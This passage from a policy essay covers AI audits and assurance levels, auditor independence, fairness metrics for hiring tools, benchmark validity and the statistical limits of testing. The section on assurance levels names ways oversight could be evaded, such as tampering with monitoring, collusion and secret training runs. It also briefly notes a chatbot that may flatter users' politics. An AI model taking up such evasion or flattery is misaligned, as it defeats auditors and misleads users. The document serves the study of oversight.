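| Part of the model (grey-box) | Some internal signals as well, such as the probabilities behind a score | Weak points that guesswork would probably miss | Most of how the model reaches a score |
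| The whole model (white-box) | Its parameters, and the chance to retrain it | Stronger evidence on whether it picks up an applicant's sex; how it fails under the strongest attacks | Why the provider built it that way, and from what data |
| Documents and data (outside-the-box) | Training CVs, code, earlier test results | Whether the provider trained it on biased grades or ignored a bad result | How the finished tool behaves |
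| Company practice | Interviews, minutes, incident records | Whether staff follow the written procedures | Whatever staff conceal |

The rows list different kinds of access, not increasing levels of it. An assessor can have the whole model and know nothing about the training data, or have every document without ever having run the tool. The reviewer needed the rejected CVs and a written assumption to find the fault in the hiring tool's assurance case, and access to the model's parameters would not have replaced either.

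White-box access helps most with claims that something is absent, since an assessor can't try every possible input. Casper and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that may flatter its users' political views. An assessor who sees only its outputs can only collect conversations without such flattery. With access to the internals, the assessor can train a second program to detect from them whether a user has claimed to be conservative or liberal. If the program can't, the chatbot probably can't adjust its answers to the user's stated politics. These methods are still imperfect, but an assessor could also use them to look for traces of an applicant's sex inside the hiring tool.

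*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends output tests. It treats black-box access as the minimum for any audit because such access gives concrete evidence about the actual system, independent of its documentation. Black-box access also carries less risk than deeper access. Output tests seem right for a question such as how many qualified women reach the shortlist, where the choice of CVs matters more than the model's internals. The case for deeper access is stronger when someone claims that a model could not do something, or wants to know why it did something.

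Casper and colleagues also ask that assessors disclose their access and methods, which would take almost no effort. An employer reading "we found no bias" could then see whether the assessor had looked at the training data.

### Four levels of assurance for AI companies

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) combines access and independence in a single scale, the AI Assurance Levels (AALs). It covers frontier AI, meaning general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the best. It calls for auditors to examine whole companies, since a model can do harm even if its developer uses it only in-house. Several authors work for organisations that assess AI models, such as METR and Apollo Research, and would benefit from more auditing, but the paper is frank about what each level would miss.

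AAL-1, or limited assurance, usually takes a few weeks and covers one system. The auditors query several versions of it, with and without its filters, read a limited number of internal documents and interview key staff. They can find dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal, and glaring gaps between a company's policies and its documents. But they accept most of the company's statements without checking them. They would miss an ability that only sophisticated testing reveals, a practice that differs from the documents, and any system the company hasn't mentioned.

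At AAL-2 (moderate assurance), auditors spend months gathering evidence and rely mainly on what they gather themselves. They get partial access to the model's internals, samples of training data and logs, and records of how the company made decisions. They repeat some of the company's tests and confirm that the model they examined is the one customers use. This should expose carelessness and cherry-picked results. The auditors still assume that their samples are representative and that nobody is deceiving them, so they could miss a secret training run or a long-running cover-up.

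At AAL-3 (high assurance), a lead auditor stays for years, has full access to every model and may examine any system or decision. The auditors follow major decisions as they happen and track how the company uses its computing power, which should reveal large undisclosed training runs. They would catch most concealment, but could still miss an elaborate deception in which someone tampered with the monitoring itself, several parties colluded, or a supplier compromised the hardware.

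AAL-4, very high assurance, uses methods from the verification of arms control treaties. Several independently selected teams make unannounced inspections, test the chips for tampering and use logs that nobody can alter unnoticed. Brundage and colleagues think that the United States and China might one day need this level to verify an agreement on AI safety. Only completely new methods of evasion and unknown flaws in well-studied cryptography remain unchecked.

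As of January 2026, Brundage and colleagues considered only AAL-1 immediately achievable. They expected AAL-2 to be achievable by mid-2026 and thought the two higher levels might be possible in 2027 if serious investment began soon. They recommended AAL-1 for frontier AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies.

The requirements for independence get stricter as the levels rise. AAL-1 auditors only have to disclose conflicts of interest. AAL-2 requires waiting periods for people who move between auditors and AI companies, and limits how heavily an auditor can depend on one client. The audited company can pay the auditor at both of these levels, but at AAL-3 the money must come from someone else. This is practical, since only the lower levels are currently achievable, but it means that the company may be paying the auditors who have to trust it most.

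Brundage and colleagues want progress by the end of 2026 towards payment models that don't make auditors financially dependent on the companies they audit. Insurers could pay, for example, since they lose money when someone underestimates a risk. The money could also come from an industry levy, large business customers or a fund run by a regulator. Brundage and colleagues don't choose between these options because there is little evidence on how well any of them works. A new source of money also wouldn't remove every conflict, because an assessor that takes no fee still needs the developer's permission to test its next model and may soften a criticism to keep that access.

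### Secrecy, cost and the shortage of assessors

Companies have good reasons to limit what outsiders see. If a model leaked, competitors would gain the benefit of years of work, and criminals could remove its safeguards. Google told the EU in 2021 that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system's performance than direct access to source code. Casper and colleagues call that claim unsubstantiated.

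Casper and colleagues think a developer can give deep access without letting the model leave its servers. A suitable interface could let an assessor run any analysis on the model but not copy it, which they call de facto white-box access. Or the assessor could work at the developer's premises under a confidentiality agreement, much as international inspectors visit nuclear facilities. The developer's employees already know many of the secrets an assessor would learn, and competitors regularly try to recruit them.

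This answers much of the trade-secret objection but not all of the security objection. Some outputs of an analysis could let an assessor reconstruct the model, and nobody has yet designed an interface that is secure, flexible and comprehensive at once. Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute have tried a system that protects both the model and the assessor's tests, but only on small models not in commercial use.

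Cost is a more serious objection for small companies. Brundage and colleagues very roughly estimate that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000, an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, and the higher levels several million a year. The largest AI developers can afford that, but a small company that sells a hiring tool probably can't. The scale isn't meant for such products anyway. The company could still borrow the underlying idea and have its assessor list which of the company's statements they checked and which they took on trust.

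Qualified people are also scarce. Brundage and colleagues estimated that specialist organisations had only a few hundred full-time staff working on frontier AI safety. Many experts own shares in AI companies or used to work for them, so a strict rule against conflicts of interest would shrink the pool further. As a compromise, Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from holding a direct stake in the company they audit, but would let a recent employee work on a narrow technical question as a subcontractor. Such exceptions are reasonable while the field is small, provided the auditors publish them, but the shortage would no longer justify them once the pool had grown.

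The last reply is that insiders are better placed to prevent harm. An in-house auditor at the hiring tool's provider could question the old grades before anyone trained the model on them, whereas a journalist could investigate only after the tool had ranked real applicants. Birhane and colleagues accept that internal auditors have earlier and deeper access, but point out that these auditors can struggle to persuade managers to act and may face retaliation. Outsiders choose their own questions and can publish the answers, but they often lack information and are easier for companies to ignore.

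Each kind of auditor can therefore do something the other can't, and a sensible provider would use both. Supporters of the independence view can accept this. They object when an employer or regulator relies on in-house work, or on work the provider commissioned and controlled, as if a disinterested person had done it.

### American proposals in 2026 and who counts as independent

The United States moved quickly on outside assessment in 2026, mostly for the largest developers. In May the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body, signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test their models before release. The companies may supply versions with reduced safeguards, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* (2026). Government testers don't rely on fees from developers, but under agreements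 like these they still need the developers' cooperation.

An executive order followed on 2 June, supported by a voluntary framework for federal review of frontier models. The framework was still confidential in September, when ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked President Trump to publish it. Without access to it, outsiders can't tell what a completed review means. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), a discussion draft from the same day as the order, contains a subtitle on transparency, independent verification and whistleblower protection.

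*These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits of frontier AI* summarises laws passed in Illinois, California and Virginia. Its publisher, Transparency Coalition, is an advocacy group that advised lawmakers on some of them. Illinois now requires independent third-party audits of frontier developers every year. California is setting up a register of AI auditors and forbids anyone not on it from carrying out or offering an AI audit, which is much stricter than Britain's voluntary code. Virginia has asked a legislative commission to recommend how the state should license auditors.

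On 29 September, Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and NVIDIA signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI. Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that developers should have internal controls, an internal team that checks them, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee that receives all their reports. The accord has no legal force, though Trump called it morally binding. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up part of the message to the companies as "police yourselves".

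The accord doesn't define "independent". Avani Desai heads Schellman, a firm that sells accredited AI assurance and would gain from strict rules on who may provide it. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that two developers could meet the same commitment with assessments of very different rigour. An evaluator might review controls it had helped to design. She wants minimum qualifications, disclosure of conflicts and independent quality reviews. Her criticism is sound despite her commercial interest. But the developer could still choose and pay the assessor under all three remedies, and rules on qualifications didn't prevent false reports in Gujarat.

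People also disagree about what "independent" means. Under the ISO/IEC definition, a consultancy hired by the hiring tool's provider can still count as a third party, as long as the provider doesn't control its work. Birhane and colleagues would call the same consultancy an internal auditor because it has a contract with the provider. Brundage and colleagues would accept it as independent if it met their rules on conflicts, but they would not accept the provider's own audit department. If a law requires an "independent" audit without defining the term, the developer can choose among these meanings.

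Some reformers would avoid the problem by having one independent body test every model, or by placing outside assessors inside companies. *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026), from the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), reviews these ideas and warns that a badly designed system could protect AI companies more than the public. It cites New York City's law on audits of hiring tools as one that seems too narrow to have changed much. CDT's companion piece, *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026), adds that outside assessment could reduce conflicts of interest, but that even a disinterested assessor will find it hard to build tests that reliably measure the right thing.

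### An experiment that could settle the question

Much of this dispute is about facts that a trial like Gujarat's could test on hiring tools. Suppose a regulator had 400 tools awaiting assessment. For each one, it could decide at random whether the provider or the regulator chooses the assessor, whether the provider or a central fund pays, and whether the assessor sees only outputs or also documents and training data. Each of the eight combinations would cover 50 tools. Because the three conditions vary separately, the regulator could compare 200 tools with 200 others on each condition and measure individual effects that the Gujarat trial could not separate.

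A second team would then retest a random sample of the tools and count how often the first assessor had wrongly passed one. If false passes were about equally common whoever chose and paid the assessor, the independence view would be wrong on its central point, and the money would probably be better spent on training. If the rate of false passes depended mostly on access, regulators should worry less about fees and more about what providers must disclose.

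There are too few frontier developers for a trial of this kind. Researchers could instead plant known faults in test models and see which kinds of access let auditors find them. To study the conflict of interest, they could tell some auditors that the developer will decide whether to hire them again.

The trial on hiring tools would be harder to organise than Gujarat's in one respect. Chemists agree on how to measure sulphur dioxide, but someone would have to decide how to measure fairness before the second team could fail any tool.

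## Can an ethical principle become a measurable property?

Fairness is what social scientists call a construct. Like intelligence or social class, it can't be observed directly, so they measure it through things they can observe. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) brought these methods to computing. It argues that computer scientists tend to confuse the measurement with the construct, and so don't check whether the two match.

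One example comes from American healthcare, where models select patients for programmes that give extra help to people with complex needs. Need is hard to measure, so many of these models predict what a patient will cost instead. But patients who have trouble getting to see a doctor cost less than equally sick patients who don't, and Black patients in the US have that trouble more often. Only 18% of the patients selected by one such model were Black. Even if the model had predicted costs perfectly, it could still have missed patients who needed the extra help.

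Construct validity is how well a measurement captures the concept it is supposed to measure. Jacobs and Wallach insist that it is always a matter of degree, and that people have to argue for it using several kinds of evidence. For the hiring tool, an assessor could ask whether the measure covers what applicants mean by fairness, whether it agrees with other measures of fairness, whether it actually tracks something else, and what happens to people when employers rely on it. The measure also has to be reliable. Jacobs and Wallach mention a New York teacher who scored 6 out of 100 for effectiveness one year and 96 the next, a change more likely to come from an unreliable score than from better teaching.

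*The Benchmark Trap* (2026) describes a useful way, taken from Wallach and others, to divide the path from concept to number. The path starts with a background concept, here "fairness" in all its meanings. Someone then picks one meaning and states it precisely, for instance that qualified women and men should be equally likely to reach the shortlist. The next step is an instrument, such as a set of CVs that recruiters have graded, and the last is a measurement, such as a gap of three points.

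Errors in the last two steps are technical, and a good assessor can find them, but the choice of meaning isn't a technical matter. As Mittelstadt argued, fairness is a contested concept, so a metric can capture at most one reading of it. Better statistics can't settle which reading people should want, and Jacobs and Wallach think that many disputes about fairness metrics are about this question, even though they look mathematical.

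### One tool and several readings of "fair"

Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply for a job through the hiring tool, and 500 of the men and 200 of the women are suitable. (The figures are invented, and for now the employer defines "suitable".) The tool selects 500 men, of whom 400 are suitable, and 200 women, of whom 160 are suitable.

The provider can defend this result well. In each group, 80% of the people selected are suitable, so a recruiter can trust the shortlist equally for women and men. The tool also misses 20% of the suitable people in each group, so the gap is zero on the five-point criterion used so far, which compares qualified women with qualified men.

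A critic can point out that the tool selects 50% of the men and 20% of the women. Dividing the lower selection rate by the higher gives an impact ratio of 0.4. Under the four-fifths rule, which comes from US federal guidelines of 1978, a ratio below 0.8 generally counts as evidence of adverse impact, and the tool's ratio is half that threshold. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) calls this rule the dominant legal test for adverse impact in the United States.

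Someone else might compare error rates among the unsuitable applicants. The tool selects 100 of the 500 unsuitable men, a false-positive rate of 20%, and 40 of the 800 unsuitable women, a rate of 5%. An unsuitable man is therefore four times as likely as an unsuitable woman to get an interview.

All of these figures are correct. The same conflict arose over COMPAS, software that estimates whether a criminal defendant will reoffend. ProPublica found that COMPAS wrongly rated Black defendants as high-risk nearly twice as often as white ones. Northpointe, its maker, replied that a high-risk rating meant the same thing for both groups, because similar shares of the people who received it went on to reoffend. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that the first finding followed from the second, given that 51% of the Black defendants in the data reoffended and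 39% of the white ones. She gives this identity:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

For the hiring tool, the base rate, p, is the share of applicants who are suitable. FPR (false-positive rate) is the share of unsuitable applicants whom the tool selects, and FNR (false-negative rate) is the share of suitable applicants whom it misses. PPV (positive predictive value) is the share of selected applicants who are suitable. The identity follows from counting applicants alone. Multiplying p by (1 − FNR) gives the suitable applicants selected, as a share of all applicants. Multiplying that by (1 − PPV)/PPV gives the unsuitable applicants selected, also as a share of all applicants, and dividing by (1 − p) gives the FPR.

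For men the product is 1 × 0.25 × 0.8, or 20%. For women it is 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.8, or 5%. Only the first factor differs, and it depends entirely on the base rate. The provider can't close the gap as long as the tool is equally trustworthy for both groups and misses the same share of suitable people in each.

The provider could give up one of those equalities. In each row of the table below, the tool still selects 500 men and misses 20% of the suitable people in each group, so it passes the five-point criterion. The rows differ only in how many unsuitable women the tool adds to the shortlist.

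| What the provider aims for | Women selected | Selected who are suitable (men, women) | False-positive rate (men, women) | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A place on the shortlist means the same for both | 200 | 80%, 80% | 20%, 5% | 0.4 |
| Equal error rates | 320 | 80%, 50% | 20%, 20% | 0.64 |
| The four-fifths rule | 400 | 80%, 40% | 20%, 30% | 0.8 |

In the last row, recruiters would soon notice that most of the women they interview are unsuitable and might start to distrust the tool's judgement of all women. The provider could instead meet the four-fifths rule by selecting only 250 men, but it would miss at least half of the suitable men.

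*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proves a related result for scores. Its three conditions are that a score means the same thing in both groups, that suitable people have the same average score in both, and that unsuitable people do too. A method can meet all three only if it predicts perfectly or the base rates are equal, and it can come close only if one of those is nearly true. This applies to any method of scoring, so replacing the tool with a human recruiter wouldn't help.

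Even perfect prediction wouldn't satisfy everyone, because a flawless tool would select exactly the 500 suitable men and 200 suitable women, and the impact ratio would still be 0.4. The conflict disappears when base rates are equal and shrinks a lot when they are nearly equal. If 450 of the women were suitable, a tool with the same 80% and 20% figures would have false-positive rates of 20% and about 16%, and an impact ratio of 0.9. It would pass every test mentioned so far with some margin. How much the theorems matter therefore depends on how far apart the groups' base rates are, although they are sometimes taken to mean that fairness is impossible to measure.

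The right reading for hiring depends partly on who is harmed by a mistake. A false positive can send a defendant to prison, but in hiring it benefits an unsuitable applicant by giving them an interview. Missing suitable applicants matters more in hiring, which is a reason to prefer the five-point criterion. Chouldechova calls fairness "a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one". She thinks equal selection rates suit employment, where the law or an employer may want proportionate numbers from each group, but not the prediction of crime.

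### What "suitable" hides

Every figure above except the impact ratio depends on knowing who is suitable. Jacobs and Wallach object that some fairness research assumes an applicant's quality is observable and easy to measure. COMPAS has the same problem. It defines reoffending as a new arrest within two years, and arrests reflect where the police look as well as who commits crimes.

Suppose the employer relied on recruiters' old grades that had overlooked suitable women, as in the assurance case, and that there are really 300 suitable women here rather than 200. If the tool treats the 100 overlooked women like the others whom the recruiters graded as unsuitable, it selects 5% of them, or five. It has then found 165 of the 300 suitable women and missed 45%, not 20%. Yet the share of selected women who are suitable has risen from 80% to 82.5%, so a provider that advertised only that figure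 could truthfully report an improvement.

The impact ratio's main attraction is that it can be calculated without defining "suitable". But it can't distinguish a good tool from a useless one, since picking applicants by lottery would give an expected ratio of 1. *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* (2026) sensibly proposes testing two things together: whether a language model chooses good candidates and whether it is biased.

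*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) shows how much depends on such choices in real hiring. It uses records of about 4.2 million applications to 156 employers from 2018 to 2022, all screened by pymetrics, a company that sells hiring algorithms. Applicants played online games, and a model either recommended them or did not, based on how they played. To train the model for a job, pymetrics used at least 50 of the employer's current staff in that role as good examples and random profiles from its database as bad ones, so "suitable" meant playing like the people who already worked there.

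Across all applications, the models recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white applicants, an impact ratio of 0.90. Pymetrics had earlier reported similar results. But US guidelines call for assessing each job separately. When Bommasani and colleagues did so, they found adverse impact on Black applicants in 10.6% of the positions with enough data, after correcting for the number of positions tested, even though pymetrics had tried to remove bias from each model. About a quarter of Black applicants' applications went to positions with adverse impact. Both analyses used the same metric and data, but the first pooled all applications and the second grouped them by position.

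They also found a harm that no comparison between groups would reveal. Of the people who applied to ten positions, 4% were recommended for none of them, which is more than chance would produce. An assessor who tests only one employer's tool can't see this, even though it seems unfair for the same company's software to reject someone everywhere they apply, whatever their race or sex.

The choice of which groups to compare can also hide unfairness. *Risky Analysis* (Kaye and Dixon, 2023), a report for the World Privacy Forum, a non-profit research group, describes what researchers call fairness gerrymandering. A tool can treat women and men equally well, and Black and white applicants equally well, while treating Black women badly.

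### Principles that are easier and harder to measure

Fairness is one of the harder principles to measure. Robustness is much easier, at least against changes that someone has listed. An assessor can submit 500 CVs to the hiring tool twice, in different file formats, and count how many move more than ten places in the ranking. Few people would dispute what the result means, although it doesn't cover changes that the assessor didn't try. Accuracy is harder to measure than it looks, because it depends on the disputed meaning of "suitable".

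To assess transparency, an assessor can easily check that the provider has published a description of the tool. It is harder to establish whether a rejected applicant can find out why the tool ranked her low. Developers often use two techniques to explain such outputs, SHAP and LIME. SHAP divides the credit for an output among the input features, such as years of experience or a degree. LIME approximates the model around a single decision with a simpler model. LIME isn't reliable in the measurement sense because, according to Kaye and Dixon, it relies on random sampling and can give a different explanation for the same decision when run again. They also cite a survey in which many data scientists who used SHAP couldn't accurately describe what its values meant.

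Contestability produces many numbers, but they are ambiguous. If recruiters change only 2% of the rankings that applicants challenge, the rankings may have been good or the recruiters may hardly have looked at the challenges. The assessor could find out which by submitting trial complaints about rankings known to be wrong, so contestability is more measurable than it first appears. Autonomy is probably the hardest principle to measure. The assessor can confirm that applicants may opt out of the ranking and can count those who do. But an applicant who badly needs the job may not dare to ask for special treatment, and the count doesn't distinguish her from one who is happy with the tool.

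Kim and colleagues take a different approach to properties that are hard to count. Their assessors interview everyone from managers to the people affected by a system, then grade its development and results against a rubric of good practice. They tried this on software for tagging business documents and on a public agency's tool for allocating housing assistance. They found that the method could identify problems specific to each system, though they describe the evidence as early. It would be useful to know whether two teams of assessors working separately would give a system the same grades.

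### What the 38% counts

Kaye and Dixon's report is also the source for DSIT's statement that 38% of AI governance tools have problematic metrics. VentureBeat reported that more than a third of the tools contained "faulty fixes", which makes it sound as if the tools had failed a test.

Kaye and Dixon counted something narrower. They reviewed 18 tools from governments and international organisations, most of which were guidance, questionnaires or frameworks rather than software. They included a tool in the 38% if it mentioned, recommended or incorporated SHAP, LIME or a fairness measure based on the four-fifths rule. Seven tools did, which is 38.9%. Singapore's AI Verify software uses SHAP, but Chile's standard terms for buying AI mention that LIME could be used, and a US Government Accountability Office framework cites AI Fairness 360, a software package containing a method based on the four-fifths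 rule, as an example of guidance. The OECD's whole catalogue counts as one tool, although 15 of its entries contain such measures. One more or one fewer qualifying tool would have changed the figure by over five percentage points.

The 38% is therefore weak evidence of how often these tools mislead anyone, but the worry behind it is still reasonable. The four-fifths rule was a rough check for American employers, and programmers have since built it into software that people use for other purposes and in other countries. Even in its original setting, it was never meant to be the only test of disparate impact. In 2023 the chair of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces US employment discrimination law, described it as "a check" and said that smaller differences could also count as disparate impact. Someone who sees only a green tick in a software package is unlikely to know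 this.

### Do AI benchmarks measure what their names suggest?

Developers of general-purpose models have a similar problem with benchmarks, which are sets of test questions with a rule for scoring the answers. In *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 papers that introduced language-model benchmarks between 2018 and 2024. Most papers (78%) defined what they were measuring, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Only 53% presented any evidence of construct validity, meaning that the benchmark measures what it is meant to measure, and 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. A buyer who reads that one model is "safer" than another by two points usually can't tell whether the difference is due to chance or whether the benchmark measures safety.

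Researchers can check whether a benchmark measures the property it is meant to measure. If several benchmarks measure mathematical reasoning, they should rank models in roughly the same order, and that order should differ from the one that benchmarks of something else produce. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) treats these two properties, known as convergent and discriminant validity, as the core of construct validity.

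Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran this check with 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 48 of which were usable. Reasoning and knowledge benchmarks agreed across the two groups about as well as within each group, so the two groups may not be measuring different things. Safety benchmarks had the opposite problem, because benchmarks with the same label could disagree. Those labelled as measuring bias, for example, often ranked models quite differently.

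The most worrying example is BBQ, a bias benchmark. One of its questions says that Maria and John often go to the gym together, and asks who is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell from the text. A model that picks John may be biased, but it may also just be bad at reasoning. Accuracy on BBQ tracked the reasoning benchmarks more closely than the other bias benchmarks. BBQ is often the only bias result that companies report when they release a commercial model, so a company could improve its published bias score by making its model better at reasoning.

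Some results are more encouraging. Benchmarks for refusing harmful requests and benchmarks for refusing too much gave nearly opposite rankings, as their designers intended. Desai and colleagues also warn against treating weak agreement between tests as proof of bad design, since "bias" may cover several unrelated things. If it does, it makes more sense to name what each test measures than to report a single number for bias.

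### What an imperfect measure can still do

Defenders of measurement can accept nearly all of this. Nobody could have located the disagreement about COMPAS without the numbers. Until the two sides published their figures, each could simply claim that the software was fair or unfair. The figures showed that they wanted different things and that the software couldn't provide both. Similarly, an employer will have a more useful discussion with its recruiters and some recent applicants by showing them the table above than by asking whether they value fairness.

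Crude measures can also detect obvious failures. *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking System* (2026) cites an internal Amazon recruiting tool that learned to mark down CVs containing the word "women's". No plausible idea of fairness permits that, so the objection doesn't depend on which row of the table we choose. The same is true of tests that compare two CVs differing only in the applicant's name. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) used such pairs to test language models for racial bias and found that the bias reversed direction between generations of models. An employer relying on last year's result could therefore have been wrong about which group was at a disadvantage.

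A simple test is worth repeating even when people think they know the answer, but passing it is weak evidence of fairness. A tool trained on biased grades could ignore names and still reject suitable women because of their career breaks or part-time jobs. These measures are better at showing that a tool is unfair than that it is fair, but the hiring tool's provider wants to advertise that its tool is fair.

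### Who should choose the reading

If choosing how to interpret a principle means choosing between values, statistical skill gives nobody a special right to decide. The EU's draft standard largely leaves the choice to the provider, which has the weakest claim to it because it benefits from an easy test. An assessor paid by the provider doesn't have a much stronger claim.

For hiring, legislators or a regulator should choose the reading and set a minimum, since applicants can't negotiate with an employer and the people who make the rule should answer to voters. Experts can then decide how to test it. Officials may choose badly, and the history of the four-fifths rule supports the British worry about freezing today's methods. Those are good reasons to set a review date and let regulators set different readings for different uses, but not to let each company choose, because companies can choose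 just as badly and their choices are harder to discover.

Where no such rule exists, the buyer should choose the metrics. Chile's guidance for public purchases of AI, which Kaye and Dixon describe, makes the public body rather than the vendor responsible for determining the right metrics, though the two should work together. An employer could likewise choose the metrics after consulting applicants and record its reasons in an assurance case, but it should do this before seeing any results. The assessor should also report the other measures, so that an applicant who prefers a different reading of the principle can see how the tool performs on it.

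### Interviewing people the tool rejected

Part of the dispute over measurability is empirical, and employers could resolve that part by assessing applicants' suitability without the old grades. In the example, the tool rejected 500 men and 800 women. The employer could interview a random tenth of them, 50 men and 80 women, along with everyone on the shortlist. The interviewers wouldn't know whom the tool had rejected, and would give everyone the same sample of real work to do.

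If the old grades were right, about four of the 80 women should be suitable. If the recruiters had overlooked 100 suitable women, as in the second version of the example, the number should be about 13 or 14. The employer could notice that difference with 130 extra interviews. The work sample would have to resemble the job, or the employer would only have replaced one doubtful definition of "suitable" with another.

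Researchers could repeat this with several dozen hiring tools and see whether the fairness measures rank the tools in the same order. If they mostly did, the choice between readings of fairness would matter less in practice than the theorems suggest, and regulators could pick any reasonable measure. If the rankings still differed once everyone agreed on who was suitable, more data wouldn't resolve the difference. Somebody would have to decide whether a suitable woman's chance of an interview matters more than equal numbers of men and women on the shortlist, and justify that decision to the people it disadvantages.

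## What can tests and proofs establish before a system is used?

Suppose a regulator has decided what "fair" means for the hiring tool, set the limit at five percentage points and defined who counts as suitable. The provider still has to show that the tool meets the requirement before anyone uses it. The evidence needed depends on the kind of claim the provider makes.

"The tool can read CVs written in Polish" is a claim that a system can do something, and a handful of Polish CVs will establish it. "The tool misreads no more than one CV in 1,000" is a claim about a rate, and establishing it takes many tests and some statistics. "The tool never takes an applicant's sex into account" is a claim that something never happens. One counterexample would refute it, but no number of successful tests can prove it, because the next CV could be the exception.

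Some claims that a system can't do something look like ordinary test results. If testers report that a chatbot can't help anyone build a weapon, the chatbot may lack the knowledge, or the testers may have asked in the wrong way.

Keles (2026) explains in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* that, in logical terms, a test shows that something exists, while a formal proof makes a statement about all cases. He readily believes people who report a bug, because others can check the report, but is less easily convinced by people who say they have verified a system.

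### How much a clean run of tests establishes

Suppose the provider runs 1,000 CVs through the tool and it misreads none of them. The true error rate could still be above zero, and the provider can work out how far above. If the tool misreads a share p of all CVs, it reads one random CV correctly with probability 1 − p, and n independent CVs in a row with probability (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

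(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so p ≈ 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

A thousand tests without a failure give an upper bound of 0.3% on the error rate. At any higher rate, the provider would have had more than a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. This does not mean there is a 95% chance that the true rate is below 0.3%, which also depends on what the provider had reason to believe beforehand. To lower the bound to 1 in 100,000, the provider needs about 300,000 tests without a failure. If it plans for a single failure, the bound is about 4.7/n, where n is the number of tests, and it needs about 474,000 tests.

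Whether a 0.3% bound is good enough depends on how many people the tool ranks. For an employer with 20,000 applications a year, it allows up to 60 to be misread. If all the provider's customers together receive 20 million a year, it allows up to 60,000.

Showing that a gap between two groups is small also takes more data than one might expect. In the assurance case for the hiring tool, the provider reported that the tool shortlisted 270 of 1,000 qualified women and 300 of 1,000 qualified men. The three-point gap is exact for those applicants but only an estimate for future ones, whom the claim was about. Its standard error is √(0.27 × 0.73/1,000 + 0.30 × 0.70/1,000), or about two percentage points, so the 95% interval runs from roughly −1 to 7. Even if the old grades had been right, the provider had not shown that the gap was under five points. With the same measured gap, it would have needed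 about 2,750 qualified applicants of each sex to lower the one-sided 95% upper bound to five points.

For systems that must hardly ever fail, testing runs out much sooner. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, considered requirements like the one for civil airliners, of fewer than one catastrophic failure condition per billion hours. That isn't as extravagant as it sounds, since a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure. They asked what an observer who starts out knowing nothing about a program can conclude once it has run for t₀ hours without failing. The probability that it will run for another t hours is

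t₀/(t₀ + t)

The observer can therefore give even odds that the program will keep running for as long as it has already run. To give even odds on another billion hours, the observer would first have to watch it run for a billion hours, or about 114,000 years.

Fixing faults as they appear in testing improves reliability less and less. In data that Littlewood and Strigini analysed from a command and control system, the estimated mean time to the next failure was 289 units after 6,380 units of testing and 1,054 after 74,364, so nearly twelve times as much testing made the program less than four times as reliable. The faults that cause frequent failures show up first, and those that remain may cause failures extremely rarely. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of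 Statistics*, the international safety standard IEC 61508 also contains a warning that ultra-high reliability is very difficult to demonstrate by this kind of testing.

Other evidence, such as the record of a provider with a good quality management system, can add some confidence. If all n of the provider's earlier products met their requirements, and nothing else is known, Littlewood and Strigini put the probability that the next one will too at (n + 1)/(n + 2). Eight successes out of eight give 90%, but only if the new product resembles the old ones. Littlewood and Strigini also found that a good record combined with a long test without failures supports a stronger conclusion than either alone, but not dramatically stronger.

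An employer who buys a second tool to check the first can't multiply their error rates to work out how often both will be wrong. If each misreads one CV in 1,000, both may misread the same CV more often than one time in a million, because separately written programs tend to fail on the same difficult inputs. For example, both could easily misread a CV that describes an unusual career.

### When the tests don't resemble use

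All these figures depend on assumptions that a test report may omit, most importantly that the tests resemble actual use. The provider has to draw its test CVs at random from the kind of applications the employer will receive, so a test with no errors on CVs for office jobs doesn't limit how high the error rate could be on applications for warehouse jobs. Littlewood and Strigini saw no way to predict reliability in one environment from measurements in another, because nobody knew the right terms for describing how environments differ. The tests must also use the version of the tool that the employer will run.

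The tests have to be independent too. Ten versions of each of 100 CVs make 1,000 tests, but a tool that reads one version correctly will probably read the other nine correctly, so the provider learns little more than it would from 100 tests. If the provider corrects an error and then reruns the same CVs, a second run without errors is little evidence that the tool will read new CVs correctly.

Finally, someone has to notice each failure. Many automated tools look for crashes, but Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) describes bugs that these tools rarely detect, because the software keeps running while breaking unwritten rules for how it should work. For example, if the hiring tool mistakes parental leave for unemployment, it will still produce an ordinary-looking score.

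### Right once and right every time

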